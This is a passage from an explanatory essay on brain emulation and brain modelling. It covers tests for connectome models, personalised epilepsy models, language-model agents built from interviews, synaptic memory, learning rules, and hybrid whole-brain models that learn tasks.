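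Centaur is harder to test in this way. Researchers can switch off parts of the network, but no part corresponds to rehearsal or to a brain region, so they have nothing in a person to compare the result with.

### Which tests separate the models?

The easiest way to detect a model that has only fitted the old stimuli is to test it on new ones. The rules x² and 3x − 2 both give 1 for an input of 1 and 4 for an input of 2, but for an input of 3 they give 9 and 7. The new stimuli have to go beyond the old range or differ in kind, because a model can pass an easier test by interpolating between the old ones. As the gain-and-weight example shows, some wrong models would still pass every test of this type.

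Shuffling the wiring shows whether a connectome contributes anything, but the result depends on how it is shuffled. In the fastest turn, FlyGM's error was 117 degrees lower than the random network's but only 5 degrees lower than the rewired network's, so comparing it only with the random network would greatly overstate the wiring's contribution. Even the rewired network is a fairly weak control, because swapping partners at random also destroys the brain's left-right symmetry and its clusters of closely connected cells. A stricter shuffle would swap partners only between cells of the same type.

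Trained interfaces make this comparison harder to interpret. A decoder trained on one network will fail with a shuffled one simply because the signals have changed, so each network needs its own decoder with the same amount of training. But this training can mask the difference between the networks, as it probably would have in the sphinx. An untrained interface, based on which neuron drives which muscle, avoids the problem. If the anatomy isn't known well enough, researchers can at least connect the sensors directly to the decoder. If the fly still walks, the network between them was unnecessary.

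One reviewer of Tuthill and colleagues' paper wondered whether a meaningful solution might be recognizable by the small number of neurons it uses. A small number would be an unreliable sign, because real circuits have backups. In Pugliese and colleagues' model of the fly's front legs, for example, other inhibitory cells could take over when one was silenced.

Silencing or stimulating named cells is the most demanding test, because each cell provides a separate prediction to check. This test would have exposed the sphinx immediately, because the fly has no cells that match the worm's. It also answers the reviewer's question about a model with a real fly brain inside. For instance, researchers could silence DNa02 on one side and check whether the virtual fly and a living fly change course in the same way. Activating cells at several strengths is an even better test, because silencing a cell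 completely can have the same effect in different circuits, as in the gain-and-weight example.

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether networks fitted to recordings from the cortex can predict what happens when experimenters use light to alter the activity of neurons, a situation absent from the networks' training. Standard networks predicted these effects poorly, so fitting the recordings had not been enough to give them the right mechanism. Adding some biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions.

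Researchers cannot silence a chosen neuron in a healthy person, so they would have to test a model of a human brain in coarser ways, such as against the effects of strokes, drugs and magnetic pulses through the skull. Each of these changes many thousands of neurons at once, so more wrong models would pass.

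## Could either approach preserve a particular person?

A model of a human brain could pass every test of how it responds to strokes, drugs and magnetic pulses without representing any particular person. To preserve one person, it would have to keep their memories of events, skills, temperament and way of learning. For example, a woman who learned the piano as a child may remember her first teacher, play pieces whose notes she could not write down, and be patient when she makes a mistake. She will also learn her next piece at her own pace and with her own habits of practice, so a copy that stopped learning would soon stop being like her.

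A copy could keep some of these and lose others, as some patients do. People with damage to the hippocampus can lose the ability to form new memories of events but still improve at manual skills with practice.

### Personal models for epilepsy surgery

Doctors have already tried region-dynamics models of individual patients. Drugs fail to stop seizures in about 30% of people with epilepsy, and some of these people can have surgery to remove the tissue where the seizures start. Surgeons have to infer where that tissue is, because no test measures it directly. *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, from the European research organisation EBRAINS, reports that around 40% of patients still have seizures after treatment, and that this share has barely improved in 50 years.

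Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual brain twins*, describe a model called the Virtual Epileptic Patient, which becomes personal in three steps:

1. An MRI scan supplies the patient's anatomy, which the software divides into 162 regions.
2. Diffusion MRI supplies the strengths of the long-distance connections between the regions.
3. The software estimates each region's excitability, meaning how readily it starts a seizure, from recordings of the patient's brain. Regions above a threshold count as possible sources.

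The third step is the hardest. If an electrode in region A detects a seizure two seconds before one in region B, the seizure may have started in A, or it may have started in region C, which has no electrode, and reached A first. The software simulates seizures with many different sets of excitabilities and calculates how probable each set is, given the recordings and the patient's connections. C remains a possible origin if it has a strong connection to A and a weak one to B.

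*Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of a model on the past records of 53 patients. About 60% of the regions the model flagged were also on the doctors' list (a precision of 0.6). That list is an imperfect standard, because operations based on such lists often fail.

The outcomes for the 25 patients who had surgery are more informative. According to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, when seizures continued after treatment, surgeons had left an average of 41% of the flagged regions in place. The share was smaller in patients whose seizures stopped. One patient became free of seizures only after a second operation, which removed a region that the model flagged. This pattern would be expected if the model finds tissue that surgeons missed. But a poor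 model could also produce it if some operations removed more tissue than others, because removing more tissue makes it more likely both that seizures stop and that the flagged regions are removed.

EPINOV, a randomised trial of 356 patients at 11 French centres, should give a clearer answer. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using Virtual Epileptic Patient software* lists two groups of patients, and only one group's doctors see the model's results before planning the operation. Viktor Jirsa, one of the model's creators, told MedicalExpo that treatment had finished but that patients count as free of seizures only after a year without any. The organisers have presented two case studies but no overall results. Zhao and colleagues still call such models "largely investigational".

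There is some evidence that the personal details matter. In *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models of 30 real patients' brains and simulated their seizures. EBRAINS's *Thirty New Personalised ‘Virtual Brain Twins’ Offer Ground Truth for Epilepsy Research* reports that the simulations matched recordings from inside the patients' brains better than those of a randomised cohort did. The researchers had tuned each model to its patient, so a better match was likely, but the result suggests that the models capture real differences between patients.

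Some of those differences affect thinking. *Virtual brain models* (D'Angelo, Gandini Wheeler-Kingshott and colleagues, 2026) describes work on people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. The values that made the model fit each patient's scans correlated strongly with the patient's scores on tests such as verbal working memory. A region-dynamics model can therefore contain information about how well someone remembers, but not about what they remember. Two patients with the same anatomy, connections and excitabilities would have the same model, even if one had grown up in Lisbon and the other in Helsinki.

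Fitting these models better could not recover memories that averaging has discarded, and the models are not meant to do so. Wang and colleagues want a model as simple as the medical question allows, and they say they are not trying to copy the brain in as much detail as possible.

### Language models that answer for real people

Interviews provide much of what the scans leave out. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their opinions on social issues, and based follow-up questions on their answers. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave the transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The result, often called an agent, is a functional model that contains no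 brain data.

The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did these again, which showed how consistent people are with themselves. The agents had to predict the first set of answers. The most recent version of the study uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5:

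| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People usually quote an earlier result, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats: the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. This makes the agents sound more personal than they are. By the same measure, a program that gave everyone the most common answer would score 75%, since 59.3 divided by 79.5 is 0.75. It is more useful to ask how far an agent gets from the typical person towards the individual:

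(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

The best agents cover two-thirds of that distance. Agents given only the interview cover half, and agents given only demographic facts cover about a twentieth.

Peng and colleagues had criticised demographic agents for failing to represent individuals, and Park and colleagues found the same problem. An agent given only demographic facts agreed less often with the real person (61% of answers) than with an agent that had no personal information (75%). When given the interview and survey answers, it agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the agent that had no personal information (64%).

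The results for temperament are mixed. Predicted personality scores correlated at 0.86 with the real ones, compared with 0.73 for demographic agents and 0.95 for people who retook the test. But the test asks people to describe themselves, as an interview does. The economic games recorded what people did with money, and the extra information did not improve those predictions. The agents' predictions were no closer to people's real choices than the group's average choice was, and the agents chose the most profitable option more often than real people did.

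The interviews contain the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the language model can infer that the participant probably has no supervisor at work. The way people talk contributes little, since accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the researchers replaced each transcript with bullet points.

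Predicting attitudes may not require anything like a mind, because people's opinions on different subjects tend to be correlated. A conventional statistical program, which nobody would call a copy of a person, reached 72.6%, almost the same as the best agents. It had the participants' other survey answers and had been trained on how other people answered the target questions.

An agent has no access to anything its subject didn't mention, including most memories and every skill that is hard to put into words. The average transcript has 6,491 words, or about 40 kilobytes. A simple emulation of a human brain would need at least a petabyte, which is 25 billion times as much. Much of that data would be the same in every human, but two hours of conversation cannot contain the rest. The agent invents plausible details to fill the gaps, as the language model trained on a diary does.

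The agent also does not learn as its subject does. A user can tell it about a new event, but its reaction will come partly from the transcript and partly from what the language model has learned about people in general. The study compared answers given two weeks apart, too short a time to show whether an agent's answers would change over the years as the person's do.

### Do synapses hold the memories?

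An emulation could contain memories that its subject never mentioned, if those memories are stored in tissue structure that a microscope can photograph. Most neuroscientists think learning changes synapses. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter an animal's synapses and test whether its memories change.

In 2014, Roberto Malinow's group at the University of California, San Diego, stimulated a set of nerve fibres in rats with light while giving the animals a shock, until the light alone frightened them. Stimulating the same fibres in a pattern that weakens synapses removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthens synapses brought it back. A year later, researchers in Tokyo taught mice to balance on a rotating rod and then shrank the synapses that had grown during the training, and the mice lost the skill. Shrinking synapses that had grown in the same part of the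 brain during a different task did not have this effect.

Another experiment suggests that a memory depends on which cells are connected as well as on the strength of the connections. Shortly after mice had learned to fear a place, Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT gave them a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The mice later behaved as if they had forgotten, and the synapses of the neurons involved had not strengthened as they usually do. Yet the fear returned when the researchers activated those neurons with light. The memory seems to have survived in the pattern of connections, which is what a connectome records best.

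Errors in the map could still erase memories. Linssen and Koene compare the possible effect of missing synapses to retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Suppose that recalling a face requires a particular neuron to fire, which takes at least 26 active inputs, and that learning gave it 30. The memory survives if the map omits 10% of synapses, because 27 inputs remain, but it is lost if the map omits 20%, which leaves only 24. Weaker memories would disappear first.

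Some memories may not be stored in synapses. Germund Hesslow's group at Lund University trained individual neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets to pause at a set time after a signal. The researchers sent the signal directly to the cell's input fibres, so there seemed to be no network that could have measured the interval, and they concluded that the cell itself had stored it. A map of synapses would miss such a memory. The experiment covered only one type of cell and intervals of a fraction of a second, and nobody knows how much of a person's individuality might depend on similar mechanisms.

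The loss of the brain's electrical activity at death is probably less serious. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until this activity stops, and the patients still have their old memories when they wake up, so long-term memory does not need continuous activity. Koene told MIRI that an emulation probably doesn't need the brain's exact momentary state. The emulation might not remember the last few minutes before the scan, as often happens to people after a blow to the head.

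### Why most emulations cannot learn

Even a perfect scan describes a single moment, so an emulation that is to go on learning also needs rules for how its synapses change. One well-known rule depends on the order in which two neurons fire. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly afterwards, the synapse gets weaker:

change in strength = ±A e^(−Δt/τ)

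Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap changes the synapse by 0.61%, and a 40-millisecond gap changes it by 0.14%.

Rules like this describe the results of laboratory experiments, in which researchers stimulate cells in regular, artificial patterns. It is not clear whether they also hold for natural activity. Knowledge gets poorer as the time scale gets longer:

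| Time scale | What changes | How well researchers know the rules | What a model without it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Voltages and spikes | Well, though the necessary detail is in dispute | Any activity |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Temporary strengthening or tiring of synapses | Fairly well | Realistic responses to rapid bursts of spikes |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in the strength of synapses | For laboratory stimulation, but not for natural activity | New lasting memories |
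| Days to weeks | Synapses that form or disappear | Poorly | Gradual reorganisation of the wiring |

Most emulations are frozen, meaning that they include the spikes and sometimes the temporary changes but keep the connections fixed, mainly because data are scarce. To find the rules for slow changes, researchers would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain for hours or days, in as much detail as an electron microscope gives. But electron microscopy requires dead tissue and can capture each synapse only once. Researchers can also grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and then examine their chemistry, but this too gives only one final picture of each cell, and it leaves out the effects of sleep, stress and hormones.

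Computing power is a smaller problem. Storing the extra information for each synapse would roughly double the memory an emulation needs. Modellers have also been able to test a fly's reflexes without simulating learning.

Most emulations also lack neuromodulators, since a connectome does not show which cells can detect them. These chemicals change how large groups of neurons respond, and they can determine whether a particular event causes a lasting change in a synapse. A human emulation without them would lack normal changes in mood and alertness, and therefore much of what other people recognise as temperament.

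A frozen copy of a person might manage a short exchange, because people hold a sentence in mind partly through continuing neural activity. It would then lose track of the conversation, as patients with severe amnesia do. But it would be worse off than those patients, who can still learn skills and habits.

### The person who slowly drifts

If the builders add learning rules but get them slightly wrong, one prediction is that the result would be recognisable at first but would then drift, with changes in learning, emotion and personality like those of someone on long-term medication.

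The prediction rests on a contrast between the brain's fast and slow processes. The fast ones seem robust, because people who lose a lot of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The slow ones seem delicate, because common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep interferes with the process that makes memories last. Genes matter too. Linssen and Koene cite COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory.

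These observations are evidence that small chemical differences can change a person without making them unrecognisable. They are weaker evidence for the contrast between fast and slow processes. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition, which alters the fast activity of neurons within the hour. COMT affects working memory, which lasts for seconds, so its effect is not mainly on slow learning either. Of these examples, only sleep clearly concerns how memories become permanent.

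Brain injuries are also a poor guide to the effects of errors in an emulation. An injury removes some cells and leaves the others working normally, whereas a wrong equation for one type of cell would affect every cell of that type. The effect would be more like that of a general anaesthetic, or of a sharp fall in blood sodium, which can cause confusion and seizures. An emulation might therefore go wrong within seconds, long before it had time to drift.

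The comparison with medication also assumes that the errors stop growing. If a synapse gains a fixed amount of strength, a, each day and loses a fraction, b, of its current strength, it settles at a/b, where the gain equals the loss. If both are 0.1, the strength settles at 1. If the model instead uses 0.11 for b, the strength settles at about 0.91, a lasting but limited change like the effect of a daily pill.

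If the model leaves out the loss and puts nothing in its place, a small error could make the synapse grow by 0.1% a day. It would then be 44% stronger after one year and more than six times as strong after five. If this happened to excitatory synapses across the brain, the result would be closer to a permanent seizure than to a change of personality. Real neurons have ways of preventing this, such as weakening all their inputs when they have been too active for too long. These safeguards still work in a brain exposed to a drug, but a modeller could get them wrong.

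A recognisable person who drifts is thus one of several possible outcomes, and nobody has built an emulation that could show which is most likely. That outcome requires the errors to be small, the fast activity to be nearly right and the safeguards to be in place, and all three conditions are conjectures.

Researchers also don't know how much of a person's individuality lies in the learning rules. They could work out the rules once and use them in every emulation if people differed mainly in their wiring, but COMT suggests that this is not quite true. Linssen and Koene also point to hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect, and warn that their combined effect could be large. An emulation with average chemistry might preserve a person's memories but change their temperament.

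### Checking a copy against the original

Linssen and Koene propose testing a personal emulation at several levels. At the lowest level, researchers would compare its neural activity with recordings, checking how often neurons fire, how regularly they fire, and which ones fire together. They would then give the emulation standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and movement. The most personal tests would cover the individual's own memories and professional skills.

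The emulation's test results should match the original person's, even where those were poor. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene call such tests "necessary, but not sufficient" and would run them soon after the emulation starts, because finding oneself without a biological body could change anyone's goals and personality, even if the copying had been perfect.

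Many of these tests would not distinguish an emulation from a well-informed imitation. An agent that had read someone's letters could pass a personality test and recount the best-known stories from their life, but it would have to guess about events that no document mentions. Before the scan, the person could record answers to questions about some of these events and lock them away. Because people forget and change their stories, the person would also need to answer the questions a second time, to provide the kind of baseline that Park and colleagues used. An emulation that agreed with the recordings as often as the person did on the second attempt would be doing as well as could be expected.

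Learning is harder to check because the original person can no longer be tested once the scan has destroyed the brain. Researchers could measure how quickly someone learned a new card game before the scan, then teach the emulation a different game of similar difficulty. This might reveal a large error, but it would not reveal a slow drift over several years, because no one could say how the original would have changed. Animal experiments could help if researchers trained genetically identical flies, scanned some and kept the rest alive. They could then see whether the emulations changed more than the living flies differed from one another.

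Koene suggested to MIRI that researchers should start with pieces of brain. They would divide some tissue into small subsystems, model what each does to the signals passing through it, and check that the models together behave like the original tissue. He expected this to be difficult for an arbitrary piece, and thought the retina or a very small animal might be a better place to start. He also wanted more patients to receive neural prostheses, for example in a damaged hippocampus. A prosthesis is especially useful as a test because the living patient can report whether anything has changed.

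### Same behaviour or same causes?

If an interview-based agent and an emulation both passed all these tests, people would still disagree about whether either had preserved the person. Some think it is enough for the copy to do what the original would have done. In *Virtually Human* (2014), the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argues that software with a sufficiently rich record of someone's messages, recordings and recollections could become a "mindclone", with the consciousness and identity of the original. On this view, a functional model could preserve a person without copying their neurons.

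The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the inner organisation matters. In his best-known argument, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness faded along the way, a rational person would go on sincerely describing vivid experiences they no longer had, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. The argument covers a copy whose parts interact as the neurons did, so it supports emulation but not an agent. It is about consciousness, and Chalmers is less sure that a copy made by destroying the brain would be the same person.

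The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects both routes. MIRI quotes his claim that the most important features of consciousness result from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells", which he says no computer could reproduce. Koene replies that Nicolelis gives no evidence that it matters whether the interactions are between cells or between the parts of an emulation. He adds that a good copy, like a digital recording of music, does not need infinite precision. Koene's argument is stronger, since computers simulate the weather every day even though it is also nonlinear and hard to predict. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that an emulation would soon diverge from the original, but a living person who could start the same day twice might also make different choices the second time.

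## Can the two approaches be combined?

A region-dynamics model includes measured anatomy but cannot answer questions, which an interview-based agent can do without any brain structure. Several groups have tried to combine brain structure with the ability to perform tasks in one model. Some add biological detail to a program that already performs tasks, while others start from anatomy and try to build a model that can perform them.

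### Detailed neurons in a working model

Spaun performs its eight tasks with point neurons. For this reason, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, whose group built the detailed model of rat cortex, said Spaun was "not a brain model". In *BioSpaun*, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) therefore replaced some of Spaun's neurons with more realistic ones, each with 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel.

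Spaun's designers calculate its connection strengths as if all of a neuron's inputs arrived at one point. But the replacement neurons have branches, and an input far from the cell body weakens on the way there. The team compensated by making the most distant excitatory synapses up to twice as strong, so that each input had roughly the same effect on the cell body wherever it arrived.

The detailed neurons were noisier than the point neurons. In a test circuit where 200 neurons passed a simple wave to 50 others, the typical error was 0.1 when the receiving neurons were point neurons and 0.21 when they were detailed. Despite the extra noise, Spaun still recognised 94% of handwritten digits with detailed neurons in the last stage of its visual system. Using detailed neurons in the part of its frontal cortex that keeps track of the current task made no observable difference to counting or list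 recall.

The team then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire. In the visual area, blocking half the channels hardly affected digit recognition, but blocking 72% reduced it to chance. The frontal area was more sensitive, and blocking about 20% of its channels disrupted both tasks. When counting, the model often gave no answer within the two seconds allowed. When recalling a list, it began to write the digits, but its performance after the second item was no better than chance. In both cases, the model no longer held the current task in memory.

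The frontal area may be more sensitive because it holds information in a loop, so the same loss recurs on every pass. If a drug weakens a signal by 5% on each pass, 95% of the signal remains after one pass, but only 36% remains after 20.

These tasks evidently don't require ion channels or branches, because Spaun did equally well without them. But the adjustment to the distant synapses removed much of what the branches could have contributed, so the experiment is not evidence that real brains don't use branches. The extra detail is useful for modelling drugs that block sodium channels. A point neuron has no such channels, so a modeller would have to guess how much each dose reduces its firing, whereas BioSpaun calculates the reduction from the channels. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check BioSpaun's predictions in living brains.

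### Brain wiring in trained networks

Other researchers begin with the connections between regions and train the network to do something useful. Goulas, Damicelli and Hilgetag (2021), in *Bio-instantiated recurrent neural networks*, used maps of the marmoset, macaque and human brain. Their networks follow a simple rule:

h(t) = σ(U x(t) + W h(t−1) + b)

- h(t) is the activity of all the units at step t, and h(t−1) is their activity one step earlier.
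- x(t) is the input, and U contains the strengths of the input connections.
- W contains the strengths of the connections among the units. Only this part comes from the brain map.
- b sets each unit's resting level, and σ is the curve that converts input into activity.

The maps describe regions, not neurons, so the team had to invent the finer wiring. They put four units in each region and gave each unit about 80% of the possible connections to any region that the map links to its own. Each of the four units in one region therefore connects to three in the other, which makes 12 connections. The team tried dividing the measured strength equally among these connections, so that a strength of 5 gives each one 0.42, and dividing it at random. In a third version, they ignored the measured strengths and kept only the pattern of connections.

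The networks learned two working-memory tasks. In one, they had to repeat a sequence of 3, 5 or 10 numbers. In the other, they had to judge whether the latest number matched the one 2, 3 or 4 steps earlier. The team trained 60 networks for each combination of task, species and wiring, and compared them with networks with shuffled connection weights.

Brain-based and randomly wired networks made similar errors and learned at similar speeds in all three species, except that dividing the connection strengths equally made the brain-based networks worse. Equal connections probably made the units in a region respond too much alike, so that four units contributed little more than one.

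Senden and colleagues cite this study as evidence that brain wiring significantly shapes learning. That reading is generous, since the clearest effect of the brain-based wiring was harmful and occurred in one version. Goulas and colleagues themselves conclude that the wiring gave no advantage in their set-up, but suggest that spiking neurons and more realistic learning rules might reveal one.

Training might have hidden an advantage of brain wiring by correcting flaws in the random networks. In *Brain connectivity meets reservoir computing*, Damicelli, Hilgetag and Goulas (2022) tested networks in which training could not do this, because it changed only the output connections. Brain wiring with random connection strengths again did only as well as random wiring. When the strongest connections in the brain map were also the strongest in the network, memory got worse. This disadvantage disappeared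 in much larger networks, as long as the connections between any two regions varied in strength.

These results don't settle whether wiring matters in general. Jin and colleagues found that real wiring helped a simulated fly walk, but they used a map of individual neurons and a task that flies perform. A map of a few dozen regions may be too coarse to give a network much initial advantage, especially in an abstract memory test.

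### Working memory across 30 areas

An ability can also appear in an anatomical model without training. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* (Mejías and Wang, 2022) describes in detail the 30-area macaque model that can hold information in working memory. Each area has two excitatory populations, one for stimulus A and one for stimulus B, and an inhibitory population. Counts of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where excitatory synapses form, determine how strongly each area excites itself. On the branches counted, a typical neuron has about 640 spines in the primary visual cortex and over 8,000 in some temporal areas.

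An isolated area in this model can keep itself active only if its self-excitation exceeds 0.4655. The modellers set the highest self-excitation of any area at 0.42, so no area could hold a memory alone. They gave the visual cortex a half-second signal for stimulus A. After the signal ended, the populations for A stayed active in frontal, temporal and parietal areas but not in early sensory areas. Recordings from monkeys show a broadly similar pattern.

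A simplified example shows how areas can do together what none can do alone. Suppose an area is active when its total input is above 0.5 and inactive otherwise. If an active area gives itself an input of 0.4, it becomes inactive when the stimulus ends. If two active areas also give each other 0.2, each receives 0.6 and both stay active. If neither has been active, both receive no input and stay inactive. The pair can therefore remember whether a stimulus occurred.

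Sharing the memory across areas also makes it more robust. Mejías and Wang compared a version that relied heavily on long-distance loops with one in which the top areas could hold memories on their own. Briefly silencing an important prefrontal area erased that area's memory in the second version, but in the first the other areas restored it. When the areas shared the memory, a distracting stimulus had to be about three times as strong to displace it.

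The model was not trained on a task, but the modellers did tune it. They assumed that connections from higher areas back to lower ones mostly excite inhibitory cells, because otherwise activity spread indiscriminately across the cortex. Two areas involved in eye movements could not stay active under this rule, so the modellers exempted them.

Shuffling the strengths of the long-distance connections gave similar results, although it could change how long the activity lasted in several areas. A simpler version in which every area connects to every other also has working memory. Working memory therefore seems to depend mainly on strong enough connections between areas and on differences in excitability, rather than on the exact map of connections. The map matters more for predicting which areas will be active and the effects of damaging one.

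The model can also do little. It can store which of two stimuli occurred, but it does not use that information, and it cannot distinguish a seen stimulus from a felt one unless the modellers add a gating mechanism.

Region models can include biological data other than connections. Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021), in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, measured the density of dopamine receptors across the macaque cortex and added it to a similar model. The model reproduced the known finding that working memory is best at intermediate levels of dopamine.

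### Training columns of cortex

de Leeuw, Goebel and Senden (2025), in *Biophysical Deep Learning*, use a smaller building block, the cortical column. Each column has eight populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. Measured values fix almost all the connections inside a column, while training mainly sets the connections between columns.

In one decision-making test, two columns received slightly different inputs, and the more strongly driven column suppressed the other. Training adjusted only the upper layer's activity, to match the output of an existing decision-making model. The other layers developed their own patterns, including weaker decision signals in the deepest layer, as earlier recordings from animals had shown.

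In the other test, three columns learned a logical operation called XOR, in which the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. After training, column A responded to either input and column B responded only to both. Column A excited column C, while column B tended to inhibit it:

| Inputs | Column A | Column B | Column C (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | Off | Off |
| One | On | Off | On |
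| Both | On | On | Off |

The experiments show that realistic columns can learn without losing their internal wiring. But de Leeuw and colleagues report no comparison with randomly wired columns, so it is unclear whether the wiring helped. XOR is also an easy problem that an ordinary artificial network can solve with a handful of units.

### Four criteria for a functional whole-brain model

Senden and colleagues propose to bring these lines of work together in what they call a functional whole-brain model. It would have to meet four criteria:

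- Structural grounding: its connections come from a measured map, and its regions differ in biological properties such as cell density and receptors.
- Continuous-time dynamical realism: differential equations govern quantities that a physiologist would recognise, such as firing rates, and the model stays active even without a task.
- Functional competence: the same anatomy performs tasks of several kinds, for example in vision, hearing and the planning of movement.
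- Mappable observables: the model produces signals that researchers can compare with brain scans and electrical recordings, as well as reaction times and errors to compare with people's.

None of the existing hybrids meets all four criteria. The macaque model has realistic anatomy and dynamics but only one simple ability. The networks of Goulas and colleagues learn tasks, but their units don't correspond to anything a physiologist could record. A model that met all four criteria could connect damage to symptoms. For example, researchers could weaken a bundle of fibres, as multiple sclerosis does, and see how the model's score on a memory test changed.

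The plan starts with one system, such as vision, and a few tasks. Later models would combine several systems and switch between tasks. In a proposed first experiment, an image-processing network would feed a region model of the human visual cortex, and researchers would check whether training the network changes how the region model represents images. They would also remove the feedback connections to see what changes. Given the results with random wiring, a shuffled map would also be worth testing.

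Senden and colleagues do not expect a fully functional whole-brain model within a decade and admit that the idea "may be a fantasy", but they expect the attempt to produce useful science.

### How a brain model learns a task

The proposed fitting has two stages. First, Bayesian inference finds parameter values that make the model's resting activity resemble recordings, much as the epilepsy software estimates each region's excitability. Then the model learns tasks by gradient descent, the method used to train most artificial neural networks.

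A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if one of its values changed slightly. In a layered network, a program calculates it by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. If a brain model consists of differential equations, a computer simulates it in short time steps, and the program can treat each step as a layer.

Take a single region with a time constant of 1 and an input of strength c:

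dr/dt = −r + c

If activity starts at 0 and c is 1, two steps of length 0.5 take it to 0.5 and then 0.75. Suppose the task requires 1.5. The squared error is (0.75 − 1.5)², or 0.5625. Working backwards, a small increase in c raises the final activity by 0.5 times that increase through the last step and 0.25 times through the step before, for a total of 0.75 times. The error changes at a rate of 2 × (0.75 − 1.5), or −1.5, per unit of final activity. Multiplying −1.5 by 0.75 gives a gradient of −1.125, so c should go up. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 reduces the error by about 0.11.

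This method has to store the activity of every region at every step, and a long task can have many thousands of steps. The adjoint method, which de Leeuw and colleagues used to train their columns, avoids the storage by solving a second equation backwards in time. If f stands for the right-hand side of the model's equation, the second equation is:

da/dt = −a ∂f/∂r

Here a(t) is the sensitivity of the final error to the activity at time t. Adding up a × ∂f/∂c over the whole period gives the gradient for c. In the example, ∂f/∂r is −1, so the sensitivity falls to 37% of its value with each time constant the calculation goes back. Events early in a task therefore have little influence on training. If a region excites itself strongly enough, the sensitivity grows instead, and training can become unstable.

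Gradient descent finds suitable values but is not a theory of how people learn. Senden and colleagues leave biologically plausible learning rules as a long-term goal.

### When a better score means a worse match

The values that suit a task may differ from those that match the recordings. Suppose a model has one adjustable value, the strength g of its long-distance connections. Resting scans fit best when g is 1, and the task goes best when g is 3. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

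L = (1 − λ)(g − 3)² + λ(g − 1)²

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the biological match counts. The sum is smallest when g = 3 − 2λ, which gives these results:

| Weight on biology (λ) | Connection strength (g) | Task error | Biological mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

After the first stage, g is 1 and the match with the scans is perfect. If the second stage optimizes only for the task, g moves to 3 and the match is lost, because fitting the scans first only sets g's starting value. With λ at 0.5, the task error falls from 4 to 1, while the biological mismatch rises from 0 to 1.

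No measurement of the brain determines the weight λ, so two teams with the same data could choose different values and end up with different models, each with a reasonable score.

A real brain rests and performs tasks with the same anatomy, so a conflict like this suggests that something is missing from the model. For example, a neuromodulator might strengthen the connections when a person starts a task. If the model allowed g to be 1 at rest and 3 during the task, both errors would disappear. But an extra adjustable value can also make a model fit the data when it is wrong for some other reason, so modellers need independent evidence for it, such as the dopamine receptor measurements in the macaque model.

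### What a hybrid recovers

When the two aims do not conflict, each can supply information that the other lacks. In the earlier example of two linked regions, a self-excitation of 0.5 with a link of 0.3 gave the same resting correlation as a self-excitation of 0.25 with a link of 0.45. But when the first region receives a steady input of 1, the second region settles at 1.875 with the first pair of values and at 1.25 with the other. A task that requires a response of 1.875 would therefore identify the right pair, unless the model also had a trained decoder, which could multiply 1.25 by 1.5 and hide the difference.

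With thousands of unknown values, many models would still fit both the scans and the tasks. Senden and colleagues accept this and expect to end up with a collection of plausible models instead of a single correct one.

Training can also remove biological detail that a model starts with. In the networks of Goulas and colleagues, training could not add connections between units, but it could change the strength of every existing one, so a pathway that is strong in the brain could end up with a strength near zero in the model. A unit could also excite some of its targets and inhibit others, which real neurons rarely do. Keeping the measured parts fixed prevents training from changing them, as in the fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, where the synapse counts were fixed. However, any measurement errors then stay in the model.

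A region-level hybrid contains no individual synapses, even if training preserves every measured connection. It might learn to recall lists with human-like errors, and its regions might respond to damage as real ones do, but it would still have no record of what the brain it was modelled on had learned.

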